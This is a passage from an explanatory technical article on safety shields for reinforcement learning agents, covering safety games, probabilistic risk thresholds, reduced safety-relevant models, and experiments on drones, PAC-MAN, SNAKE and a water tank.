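# Building a reinforcement learning shield from a model of only the safety-relevant part of an environment

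## What is a shield, and what does it need to know?

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that checks a learning program's actions against a model of the environment and blocks those that are unsafe according to the model. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Learning this way can cause damage, because an agent flying a drone learns to avoid walls by crashing into them. Shields come from formal methods, the field that proves properties of hardware and software from mathematical models. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gave one of the first constructions for learning agents.

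The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and for each state $s$ and action $a$ a probability distribution $P(s,a)$ over next states. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

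$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. At the start the agent knows neither $P$ nor $R$. It has to explore, which means taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict.

### Why penalties are not enough

An agent can be taught to avoid danger through a penalty in the reward, say −1 for every crash, but it has to crash to learn from the penalty. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe drone simulations that show this in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM. An agent with a collision penalty and no shield learned to avoid a second drone only after many collisions. With a shield, the agent never collided, and it learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time.

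Sometimes the accidents don't stop at all. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent on slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward and went on slipping into the lava throughout training. (These are small grid worlds with five runs per setting, so they illustrate the problem and don't measure how common it is.)

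A larger penalty can make the learned policy safer, but *ROSARL* (2023) notes that too large a penalty can slow learning, while too small a one leaves the behaviour unsafe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tested a low and a high penalty on a simple simulated vehicle keeping its lane and on a simulated quadrotor, with target paths that deliberately leave the safe region. With the low penalty, 1.8% of the vehicle's test episodes and 47.3% of the quadrotor's were safe. With the high penalty, these figures rose to 100% and 99.9%, but the vehicle's typical sideways error doubled, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. The paper's own method, which builds a safety guarantee into the controller, was also 100% safe and kept the error at 0.53 metres, so most of the extra caution under the high penalty was unnecessary. A large enough penalty can evidently produce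 a safe policy in the end, but all these figures were measured after training and don't include crashes during it.

### What counts as unsafe

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, where every violation shows up in a finite stretch of behaviour. The standard name for such a stretch is a bad prefix, and once it has occurred, no continuation can repair the run. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines the term precisely. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property. So is "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", because a drone still in the air after 31 minutes has already missed the deadline. "The drone arrives eventually" is not a safety property, because the drone might still arrive no matter how long it has been circling.

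For every safety property in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements with words like "always" and "until", there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. The automaton reads the run step by step and enters a violation state as soon as it has read a bad prefix. Two states are enough for "never touch lava". Alshiekh and colleagues also used a rule that needs memory, which forbids a robot on a grid from staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Their automaton has four states, which in effect count the steps on the bomb, and it can never leave the last one, the violation state.

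Pairing the automaton with the environment gives a combined model in which each state consists of the robot's position and the automaton's current state. Standing on the bomb with the count just started and standing there with the count at its limit are then different states, and staying put is a violation only in the second. Every safety property can then be expressed as a set $U$ of unsafe states that the agent must never enter.

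### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the actions allowed in the current state. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice before it reaches the environment. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action the agent rates highest.

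Pre-shielding leaves the decision with the learner, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, even with a finished policy that no longer learns, but it complicates assigning rewards during training. Suppose the agent chooses east and the shield executes north instead. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to north, which leaves open what the agent should learn about east. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either penalising east or giving it the same reward as north. With the second option, the agent may come to favour unsafe actions that the shield always corrects.

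With either treatment, nothing guarantees that the learned policy is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) shows this for a similar device from control engineering, a filter that uses a predictive model to correct commands. Violation rates during training were between 67% and 83% without the filter and about 0.2% with it. But every trained controller broke the constraints when tested without the filter, though larger penalties made violations rarer.

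### The wind as an opponent

All of this requires a way to sort actions into safe and unsafe. There are two main ways to do this, and Könighofer and colleagues explain both using the example of a delivery drone in a southwest wind. The drone moves over a grid whose cells are labeled with a column number and a row letter. If it flies north from 4A, it reaches 4B with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it diagonally to 5B, where there is a building. Similarly, if it flies east, it either reaches the next cell to the east or the wind carries it northeast.

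In a constructed version with concrete numbers, the building covers 5A to 5D, there are no other obstacles, and $p = 0.95$. The drone can fly only north or east, which are the only actions the review counts when it classes 4A as dangerous. If the drone could also fly west without risk, more cells would be safe.

The first method throws the probabilities away and treats the wind as an opponent in a two-player game. The agent picks an action, then the opponent decides whether a gust comes. The agent loses if the drone ever enters $U$. One solves this safety game backwards, by collecting the dangerous states $D$ from which the opponent can force a loss:

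$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action, the opponent has a reply that leads into } D_k \,\}.$$

Round one adds 4A, 4B and 4C, because flying north from any of them risks a gust into the building and flying east hits it. Cell 4D is not added, because a gust on the way north carries the drone to 5E, past the end of the building. Round two adds 3A and 3B, because whichever action the drone chose, a gust takes it from 3A to 4B and from 3B to 4C. Round three adds 2A, from which a gust leads to 3B. Round four adds nothing, because the drone can fly north from 1A, and both 1B and 2B are still clear. The computation then stops. Its running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph.

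The cells that remain form the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the drone in this region however the environment responds. In 3C it allows north and blocks east. Moving east would not cause an immediate crash, but it leads to 4C, where no choice of actions guarantees that the drone will avoid one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are minimally interfering in this sense, meaning that they block an action only if some behaviour that the model permits could afterwards force a violation.

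Cell 2A shows the method's weakness. A drone that flies north from there crashes only if three gusts come in a row, but the cell still counts as unsafe in the game.

### Putting a number on the risk

The second method keeps the probabilities. Let $x_h(s)$ be the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from $s$, that is, the probability if the agent does everything it can to stay safe. The number $h$ is the horizon. For unsafe states $x_h$ is 1, for all others $x_0$ is 0, and the rest follows by dynamic programming, one step of the horizon at a time:

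$$\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\, x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a \mathrm{risk}_h(s,a).$$

The shield allows an action if its risk is at most some threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least risky one.

At 4A with one step to go, north carries a risk of 0.05 and east a risk of 1, so $x_1 = 0.05$, and 4B has the same value. With two steps to go, the risk of north is $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.0975$. With three, it is $0.95 \times 0.0975 + 0.05 = 0.142625$, which is $1 - 0.95^3$, the chance of at least one gust during three flights north along the wall. At 3A, one column further from the wall, the three-step risk of north is only $0.95 \times 0.0025 + 0.05 \times 0.0975 = 0.00725$. The table compares the game with the three-step risks, using a threshold of 0.03.

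| Cell | Game | Risk of north | Risk of east | Allowed at δ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | dangerous | 0.000125 | 0.0025 | north, east |
| 3A | dangerous | 0.00725 | 0.0975 | north |
| 3C | safe | 0 | 0.0475 | north |
| 4A | dangerous | 0.142625 | 1 | none (fallback: north) |

Cell 2A, which counted as unsafe in the game, has a risk of one in 8,000, so the probabilistic shield does not restrict the drone's actions there.

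The horizon matters as much as the threshold. With $h = 2$, the risk at 2A would be zero, because the shortest crash from there takes three steps. With an unlimited horizon, a rare accident that can happen at any time will happen eventually, so the shield becomes nearly as strict as the game. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs.

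A threshold on each action also does not cap the total risk. In an example from the review, action B carries a 10% chance of disaster, action A carries none, and the limit is 0.1 over four steps. The shield allows B every time because the agent could still choose A at every later step. An agent that takes B all four times ends in disaster with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%. A shield could instead keep track of the risks already taken, but according to the review, such schemes tend to be over-cautious and hard to compute.

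The review's own simulation with wind used a 5% chance of a gust per cell, a horizon of 20 steps, and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds gave fewer crashes. With either of the shields that tolerated some risk, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with the zero-risk shield, which sent the drone on a long detour around the building. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest and narrowest path, where the risk of collision was relatively high.

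### What the computation leaves out

Neither calculation used the reward, the package's destination, or the temperature, which Könighofer and colleagues mention as another feature that such a model can drop. Alshiekh and colleagues give an even clearer example, a controller that learns to run a hot-water tank using little energy. The tank holds 100 litres, the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second while the valve is open, the outflow is at most 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Those bounds are enough to work out that the valve must not be opened when the tank contains more than 93 litres. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which is unknown, but the shield doesn't need this information.

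A shield therefore needs a model of only part of the environment, which *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the safety-relevant fragment of the MDP. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), however, write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that traditional shielding relies on a complete model of the environment for its long-term guarantees. The two descriptions are compatible if a "complete" model is one that covers everything that can lead to an unsafe state within the horizon, even if the task is unknown. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that engineers seldom know even the safety-relevant dynamics in practice.

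A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the fragment allows. In the words of the 2025 review, the guarantee is "always relative to the world model". The correctness proof by Alshiekh and colleagues has the same condition, since it shows that a violation can occur only after the environment has done something the model rules out. For example, a shield computed for a southwest wind guarantees nothing when the wind blows from the west.

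## How is a shield built from a safety-only model?

The drone's shield required only one fact about the weather, the chance of a gust, which was the same in every cell. Vehicles and other robots are harder to model because their next move depends on their own position and often on the agent's. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) presents a construction for this case. It combines a map and a statistical description of how the vehicles or robots behave into an MDP without rewards, then computes the risk of every action in that MDP. The agent then learns its task in the full environment with the shield active.

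A first version of the paper went online in July 2018 as a preprint, later titled *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Some of the preprint's results differ from those in the published paper, and its early form also used a different rule for blocking actions.

### The map and the task

The map is a directed graph $G = (V, E)$, which Jansen and colleagues call the arena. Its nodes are positions, and its edges are moves between them. The agent (the "avatar" in the paper) and each adversary stand on a node and pick one of its outgoing edges. An adversary need not be hostile, so a forklift doing its normal work counts as one. Some combinations of positions are unsafe, such as two vehicles on the same node.

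The rewards are a separate layer on top of the map. A token function gives each edge a 1 if its token is active and a 0 if it is inactive, and the agent earns a reward when it takes an edge with an active token. In the paper's example of a self-driving taxi, the tokens belong to the places where passengers get in or out, and each place gives a reward only once. The safety requirement might be that the probability of hitting another car stays below 0.5%, which doesn't depend on whether a passenger is still waiting at the station.

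In a constructed example, a warehouse has six crossings in two rows, with a, b, c above d, e, f. Two-way corridors connect neighbouring crossings, which makes 14 directed edges, and ten of these carry a token for a parcel. The agent shares the warehouse with one other robot.

### How the other robot moves

Jansen and colleagues observe each adversary in smaller arenas that resemble the real one. They stop when they are confident that more data would make little difference. The preprint mentions Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to lie from the true probability, as a way to decide how much data is enough, but the published text does not.

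To get by with less data, they group the agent's possible positions into zones as seen from the adversary, such as near and far or north and south. Formally, for an adversary at node $v$, a function $z_v: V \to C$ gives every node a colour from a finite set $C$. The assumption is that the adversary behaves the same way wherever in a zone the agent is. The observations go into a histogram $h(e, c)$, which counts how often the adversary took edge $e$ while the agent was in a zone of colour $c$. Dividing by the total gives the behaviour model, the probability that an adversary at $v$ moves to $v'$:

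$$B(v,c)(v,v') = \frac{h((v,v'),c)}{\sum_{(v,u)\in E} h((v,u),c)}.$$

Suppose the other robot in the constructed warehouse is at e. From there, a and d form the west zone, b is the north zone, and c and f form the east zone. In 40 observations with the agent in the west zone, the robot went to d 24 times, to b 12 times and to f 4 times. Its behaviour model therefore assigns probabilities of 0.6 to d, 0.3 to b and 0.1 to f, whether the agent is at a or d. In 40 more observations with the agent at b, the robot went to b 20 times and to d and f 10 times each, so the probabilities are 0.5 for b and 0.25 each for d and f.

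Zones describe relative positions, so counts from a small arena carry over to a large one. Under this formula, a move that never occurred in the data gets probability zero. Jansen and colleagues mention softmax as another way to turn counts into probabilities, which would give unobserved moves a nonzero probability.

### Positions and whose turn it is

The map and the behaviour models together determine the safety-relevant fragment. With $m$ adversaries, its states are

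$$S = V^{m+1} \times \{0, \dots, m\},$$

that is, a position for everyone and a counter for whose turn it is. When the counter is at 0, the agent chooses an edge and moves along it with certainty. When it is at $i$, there is nothing to choose, and adversary $i$ moves at random according to its behaviour model. The counter then goes up by one and returns to 0 after the last adversary. (The published text has it wrap around modulo $m$, evidently a slip for $m+1$, which is what the later paper on online shielding has.)

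In the warehouse, suppose the agent is at a, the other robot is at e, and it is the agent's turn to move. The state is (a, e, 0). If the agent goes to d, the next state is (d, e, 1), and the robot moves. With probability 0.6 it also goes to d, and the two collide. With probability 0.3 the state becomes (d, b, 0), and with probability 0.1 it becomes (d, f, 0). The risk of going to d is therefore 0.6 over one round, compared with 0.5 for going to b.

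This model has $6 \times 6 \times 2 = 72$ states. A model that also tracked the parcels would need a copy of all 72 for every combination of active and inactive tokens. Ten tokens have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so the full model has 73,728 states. An eleventh token would double the full model's size and leave the reduced model at 72 states. The reduction loses no accuracy as long as the tokens affect neither the available moves nor the other robot's behavior.

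In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the player steers a figure through a maze, eating dots (the tokens) and trying to avoid ghosts. For the classic maze, Jansen and colleagues put the reduced model at roughly $10^{12}$ states and the full one at $10^{50}$. The full model is larger by a factor of $10^{38}$, which is about the factor that 126 dots would contribute if each can be present or eaten.

Jansen and colleagues note that one could compute the best safe policy directly, without learning, if one knew the rewards in advance and could handle the full model. They add that the number of token combinations rules this out for all but very small examples. Their method therefore uses exact computation to deal with collisions and trial and error to collect the dots.

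### Which actions the shield blocks

The risk $r(e)$ of taking an edge $e$ is defined as in the drone example, but the threshold works differently. Instead of a fixed cap, Jansen and colleagues use the lowest risk available in the same state as the yardstick, and in their rule $\delta$ is a factor between 0 and 1. The shield allows

$$\{\, e : \delta \cdot r(e) \le \min_{e'} r(e') \,\}.$$

For $\delta > 0$, this means an action may be at most $1/\delta$ times as risky as the safest one. The shield allows only the safest actions when $\delta = 1$ and blocks nothing when $\delta = 0$. In a made-up example, a state has three actions with risks 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40, so the right-hand side is 0.02.

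| Risk | δ · risk at δ = 0.3 | Allowed? | δ · risk at δ = 0.5 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.006 | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | yes | 0.025 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.120 | no | 0.200 | no |

The paper's formal definition uses a ratio of two risks, but its introduction seems to describe a difference, saying that the shield blocks an action that raises the probability of a violation "by more than a threshold δ" over the optimum. The ratio fits the paper's statement that a larger $\delta$ makes the shield stricter. Under a difference rule, a larger $\delta$ would make it more permissive.

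A relative rule always leaves the agent at least one action, even where all choices are bad, because the safest action passes for every $\delta$. However, the rule can block actions that carry very little risk. If the lowest risk is zero, the condition becomes $\delta \cdot r(e) \le 0$, so any positive $\delta$, however small, allows only actions with zero risk and forbids even a one-in-a-million risk. This happens to the drone in cell 3C, where north carries no risk. In 2A, east is 20 times as risky as north (0.0025 compared with 0.000125), so a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ blocks east, although the fixed cap of 0.03 allowed both.

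At the other end, once the lowest risk is at least $\delta$, the shield allows every action, because no risk exceeds 1. The agent at crossing a in the warehouse faces risks of 0.5 and 0.6. With $\delta = 0.5$ it may take either action, and it could also take a third corridor, if there were one, where a crash was certain. The shield therefore becomes more lenient as the agent's situation becomes more dangerous. Jansen and colleagues note that $\delta$ may vary from state to state and that in critical situations the shield can allow only the safest action, which amounts to setting $\delta = 1$ there, but the user has to set this up.

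The 2018 version allowed an action if its probability of staying safe was at least $\delta$ times the highest such probability. In the example, the safety probabilities are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The threshold is $0.3 \times 0.98 = 0.294$ for $\delta = 0.3$ and $0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.49$ for $\delta = 0.5$, so all three actions are allowed at both settings. This rule blocks the worst action only when $\delta$ exceeds about 0.61.

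The difference still matters in practice because *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021), which presents a program for building shields, defines its relative threshold in the same way as the early version. Copying a threshold from the published 2020 rule into this program, or the reverse, therefore produces a different shield. One example in *TEMPEST* uses a factor of 0.95, which would allow the actions above with risks of 0.02 and 0.05. The same factor under the 2020 rule would allow only the safest action. When some action has no risk, a factor of 0.95 on safety probabilities still allows risks up to 0.05, so the *TEMPEST* rule doesn't limit the agent to risk-free actions.

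Like the fixed cap, both rules limit the risk of each action, not the total risk over a series of actions. Jansen and colleagues consider a stricter variant that assumes the worst later choices instead of the best. They warn that it may leave some states with no permitted action and restrict the agent too much.

### Getting the computation down to size

$10^{12}$ states are far fewer than $10^{50}$ but still far too many to analyse at once. The study used Storm, a model checker (a program that computes such probabilities exhaustively), on models of around a million states. Several simplifications reduce the $10^{12}$ states to that number.

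They limit the horizon to ten steps because, without a limit, the probability of a violation was often one in their examples. Errors in the estimated behaviour models also add up over a longer horizon. A short horizon leaves fewer states to consider, since most of the maze can't be reached within ten steps.

This last effect helps because the method computes the shield one state at a time. For each state in which the agent has a decision to make, it builds only the part of the model that the agent can reach within the horizon and computes the risks there. The states can be handled separately because the shield never removes the safest action. The lowest achievable risk is therefore the same with the shield as without it, and the risks in one state don't depend on what the shield blocks in another. The separate computations can run in parallel and need little memory.

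The number of adversaries is a problem that dropping tokens doesn't touch. A second robot in the six-crossing warehouse raises the reduced model from 72 to $6^3 \times 3 = 648$ states, and every further one multiplies it again. So Jansen and colleagues compute the risk from each adversary in a model that contains no others, and combine the results by inclusion-exclusion. For two adversaries with risks $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined risk is

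$$p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2.$$

If the risks of crashing into the two robots are 0.04 and 0.10, the formula gives a combined risk of 0.136. Two robots now require two models of 72 states each instead of one model of 648 states. The formula treats the two crashes as independent, which they are not if the route that avoids one robot leads towards the other.

Some settings allow the shield to be built with even less computation. Adversaries too far away to reach the agent within the horizon can be left out of the calculation. The shield can also be limited to the few places where decisions are critical, as in a warehouse simulation where it covered only the crossings nearest the exit.

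Because the shield stores the risks and not just a list of permitted actions, changing $\delta$ requires no new computation. The authors use this for what they call iterative weakening. If the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers $\delta$ by a small amount until progress resumes. In the example with three actions, going from 0.5 to 0.3 would open up the action with a risk of 0.05. This helps with an agent that hides in a corner, but it also means that the strictness of the shield depends on how well the task is going. (The preprint contains a more elaborate scheme, in which an optimisation program picks the least harmful actions to unblock so that some path to progress always stays open. It did not make it into the published version.)

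### The PAC-MAN experiment

The main test was on PAC-MAN mazes of different sizes with one to four ghosts. A behaviour model for each ghost was learned in small arenas and transferred to the larger mazes. The agent gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. It gained 500 points for clearing the maze and lost 500 for being caught, and either event ended the episode.

The agents learned by approximate Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action from a few hand-picked features of the situation. The three features here were the distance to the closest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The paper calls the resulting agents "basic reflex controllers". Each agent was trained for 300 episodes, once with a ten-step shield that used iterative weakening and once without a shield. The figures in the table are averages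 over training, and a win means that the agent cleared the maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Time to build shield (s) | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without | Win rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | −220.79 | −40.52 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
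| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | −129.25 | 339.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one ghost, the unshielded agent was caught in 96% of its training games and the shielded agent in 16%. The benefit shrank as ghosts were added. In the largest maze, the win rate was zero with or without the shield, although the score was almost 470 points higher with it.

Both can be true because of how the game is scored. An episode without a win ends in capture, so the agent lost 500 points at the end of practically every game in that maze. Without that penalty, the shielded agent averaged about 840 points per game from dots, minus the penalty for steps, and the unshielded one about 371. The shield kept the agent alive long enough to eat many more dots, but the ghosts still caught it in the end. This is a poor safety result, since the shield was supposed to keep the ghosts from catching the agent. Jansen and colleagues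 attribute the failure to the horizon, because looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being encircled by three or four ghosts. By the time the trap shows up in the calculation, every move is dangerous, and the relative rule then allows almost any of them.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The paper gives neither the value of $\delta$ nor the number of training runs behind each average. In the preprint, the win rate for a 9 × 7 maze with one ghost and the same 5,912 model-checking calls rises from 0.08 to 0.52, whereas in the paper it rises from 0.04 to 0.84. The shield clearly improves the win rate in both versions, but the gap of 32 percentage points between the two shielded win rates suggests that the exact figures depend heavily on the run or on details of the set-up. The two versions give identical scores and win rates for the mazes with three and four ghosts.

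The preprint also reports tests of the agents after training, over ten games each. In the four-ghost maze, the shielded agent averaged a score of 397, compared with −166.6 for the unshielded one, and again neither won a game.

Building the largest shield took 19,941 seconds, or about five and a half hours, on one processor core. Each call to the model checker took less than a tenth of a second on average, but every possible situation needed its own set of calls, and most of these situations don't occur in any given game.

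### Computing risks on the way to the next decision

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shield instead computes risks only for the next decision. This works because many agents don't decide at every step. A robot that has entered a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the far end, so the shield can compute the risks in the meantime.

When the agent sets off for the next crossing, the shield builds a small MDP that starts from the current positions of the agent and the adversaries. Only the adversaries make decisions during the trip, so there are several possible situations on arrival, each with a probability. For each corridor leading on from the crossing, the shield computes the minimal probability of a violation over the following $h$ steps in each situation, then averages these values, weighted by how likely each situation is. Suppose the adversary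 has a 0.7 probability of being in a place where turning left carries a risk of 0.1, and a 0.3 probability of being in another where it carries a risk of 0.4. The risk of turning left is then $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.19$. If the adversary commits to the second place before the agent arrives, the shield recalculates the risk as 0.4, provided there is time.

The blocking rule is the ratio rule from 2020. The behaviour model is simpler than before because an adversary's choice of route depends on its own location and no longer on the agent's zone. According to the paper, more complex behaviour would hardly affect the computation times.

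The test was a two-player version of the computer game SNAKE, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut the other off. On one map, the maximum time over 200 computations stayed below one second for every horizon up to 17 steps. At 20 steps, the average was under a second and the worst case was about three. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. The paper contrasts these times with the roughly six hours needed to compute the PAC-MAN shield, which had a ten-step horizon. The six hours cover every situation, whereas each SNAKE computation covers one decision. For an agent that visits only a small share of the possible situations, the time per decision is the relevant figure.

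During training with the shield, a simple Q-learning agent never lost a game through a collision. In 100 games after training, the shielded agent won 96, and the agent trained without a shield won 54.

Another experiment in the same paper tested whether an agent can learn safe behaviour from its shield if it also receives a penalty of −100 for every action the shield blocks. The agents used deep Q-learning, with a neural network in place of hand-picked features, and earned rewards that encouraged them to cut off the other snake. Each played 1,000 games without a shield after training. The agent trained without a shield won 870, the one trained with an ordinary shield won 698, and the two trained with penalties for blocked actions won 741 and 776, depending on the threshold. With a shield switched on for the test, all four won between 906 and 925. The paper's tentative explanation is that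 the penalty is for actions that could lead to a crash several moves later, which makes it harder to learn from than an actual crash.

Online shielding has no known bound on computation time in advance, so the agent has to be able to wait if it reaches a decision point before the shield is ready. The horizon should be longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points. If the agent has to decide at every step, there is hardly any time to compute the shield, and the models are no longer small. The method suits high-level planning in a factory, where a single task may take minutes.

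### From a model file to a training script

Until recently, this took a lot of engineering. TEMPEST, a 2021 program that extends Storm, writes each shield as a table of states and permitted actions. To use the shield in training, people had to parse the table and write code to connect it to the learning software, which is usually in Python. With tempestpy, Pranger and Könighofer have reduced this to three steps in a Python script.

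The user first writes a model of the safety-relevant fragment in the language of PRISM, another model checker, and then gives the safety property as a query. For instance, `Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"]` computes the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The tool computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and a threshold such as 0.05 turns these risks into a shield. The user then wraps the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield through Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. The threshold is a fixed cap with a fallback, as in the drone shield, rather than the 2020 ratio. This avoids two problems with the ratio rule, because an action with a tiny risk stays allowed even when another has zero risk, and a hopeless state no longer allows every action.

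The user also has to write the abstraction map, a Python function that takes what the agent observes and returns the matching state of the reduced model. For PAC-MAN, it would keep the positions and discard the dots and the score. The function must also round any continuous quantities, such as a distance in metres, to the model's grid. An error in the map would make the shield look up the risks of the wrong state.

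For one family of environments, users don't have to write the model or the map themselves. Pranger and Könighofer extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles, unreliable actions and other moving agents, and their version generates the PRISM model automatically. If a world contains an adversary, the generated model treats it as an opponent in a game, so no histogram is needed and the risks are calculated for the adversary's worst possible behavior. In their test with a patrolling adversary and a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent was still running into the adversary at the end of training, and its reward stayed low.

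According to Pranger's notes in *TempestPy*, users must first build TEMPEST itself from source. The sample code there uses `compute` for the central call, while the paper's listing uses `build`, so the interface was apparently still changing.

Model size is the greater restriction. The tool stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say limits it to small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues say the best shielding methods can handle billions of states. The reduced PAC-MAN model has $10^{12}$ states, too many even for those methods, so a tempestpy user shielding a game of that size would still have to split the problem by state and by ghost, as Jansen and colleagues did.

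## When is it sound to leave dynamics out?

The PAC-MAN shield works with a model that leaves out the dots, and the water tank's shield works with one that leaves out the heater. Könighofer and colleagues describe this as disregarding "any features irrelevant to safety", but people can't reliably tell by intuition which features those are. For example, the weight of a parcel on a robot's back may make the brakes less reliable, even though the parcel seems relevant only to the task.

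Leaving dynamics out is sound if the reduced model is either an over-approximation or an exact quotient of the real environment. Both are defined using an abstraction map $\alpha$, which merges all full states $s$ that have the same reduced state $\alpha(s)$, such as PAC-MAN states that differ only in their dots. An over-approximation allows everything the real environment can do, and possibly more. An exact quotient also has the same probabilities as the real environment. A shield that treats the environment as an opponent needs only an over-approximation, while a shield that computes risks needs the right probabilities, or at least a safe bound on them.

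### Allowing everything that can happen

Alshiekh and colleagues write the reduced model as an automaton. At each step, it reads the current reduced state and the agent's action, and it enters an error state as soon as it reads something that the model rules out. The model is an over-approximation if no real run ever leads to the error state. In symbols, for every run $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ that can occur in the full environment, the automaton must accept

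$$(\alpha(s_0), a_0)\,(\alpha(s_1), a_1)\,(\alpha(s_2), a_2)\dots$$

The reverse need not hold, so the model may allow runs that never occur in reality.

A shield based on the safety game is sound if its model allows every response the real environment can produce. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in the winning region after every response the model allows, so the agent also stays there after the real one. Omitted features may influence which response occurs, but they do no harm as long as they never produce a response that is missing from the model.

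The water tank example shows how little the model has to contain. Given the known bounds on inflow and outflow, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a second with it closed. The reduced model has one state for each whole litre from 0 to 99 and allows every change within these bounds. The automaton for the safety property has six working states, which record the valve's setting and how long the valve has been in that setting. The game combines these into 600 states and adds one for failure and one for runs outside the model, for a total of 602.

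The valve must keep each new setting for three seconds, so the shield has to account for the worst that can happen in that time.

| Valve | Level at the start | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 | safe |
| opens | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 | overflows |
| closes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | safe |
| closes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | runs dry |

The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above level 93 and closing it below level 4. If the valve closes at level 4, the tank may hold only 1 litre three seconds later, and the shield then forces the valve to reopen. This works because the inflow of at least 1 litre a second covers the largest possible outflow. If the inflow could drop to half a litre a second, the tank could run dry even with the valve open, and no shield could prevent it.

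The model can leave out the heater because the water level doesn't depend on it. The model is therefore an over-approximation for any heater, including one whose energy use the engineers have misjudged.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated tank whose energy use had several local minima, which can trap a learner in a mediocre policy. They computed the shield in less than a second. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

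However, an over-approximation can make a shield stricter than the real environment requires. Suppose the real inflow is always 1.5 litres a second. Opening the valve at 94 litres could then never raise the level above 98.5 within three seconds, but the shield would still forbid it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but their proof doesn't rule this out. For each blocked action, they construct another environment that fits the same model, in which everything the model allows has a positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next. The shield has to work in all environments that fit the model, so only a more precise model would let it be less strict.

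### Matching the probabilities

Computing a risk requires accurate probabilities as well as a list of possible outcomes. Suppose a model assumes that a robot's brakes fail 5% of the time, but they actually fail 30% of the time. The model includes both possible outcomes, stopping and crashing, but the crash risk it gives is one sixth of the true risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state what a reduced model needs instead. The map $\alpha$ gives an exact quotient if any two states $s$ and $s'$ that it merges satisfy three requirements (plus a technical one for infinite models):

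1. They have the same labels, which are the facts that the safety property refers to, such as "crash".
2. They have the same available actions.
3. Each action has the same probability of leading to each reduced state $\xi$:

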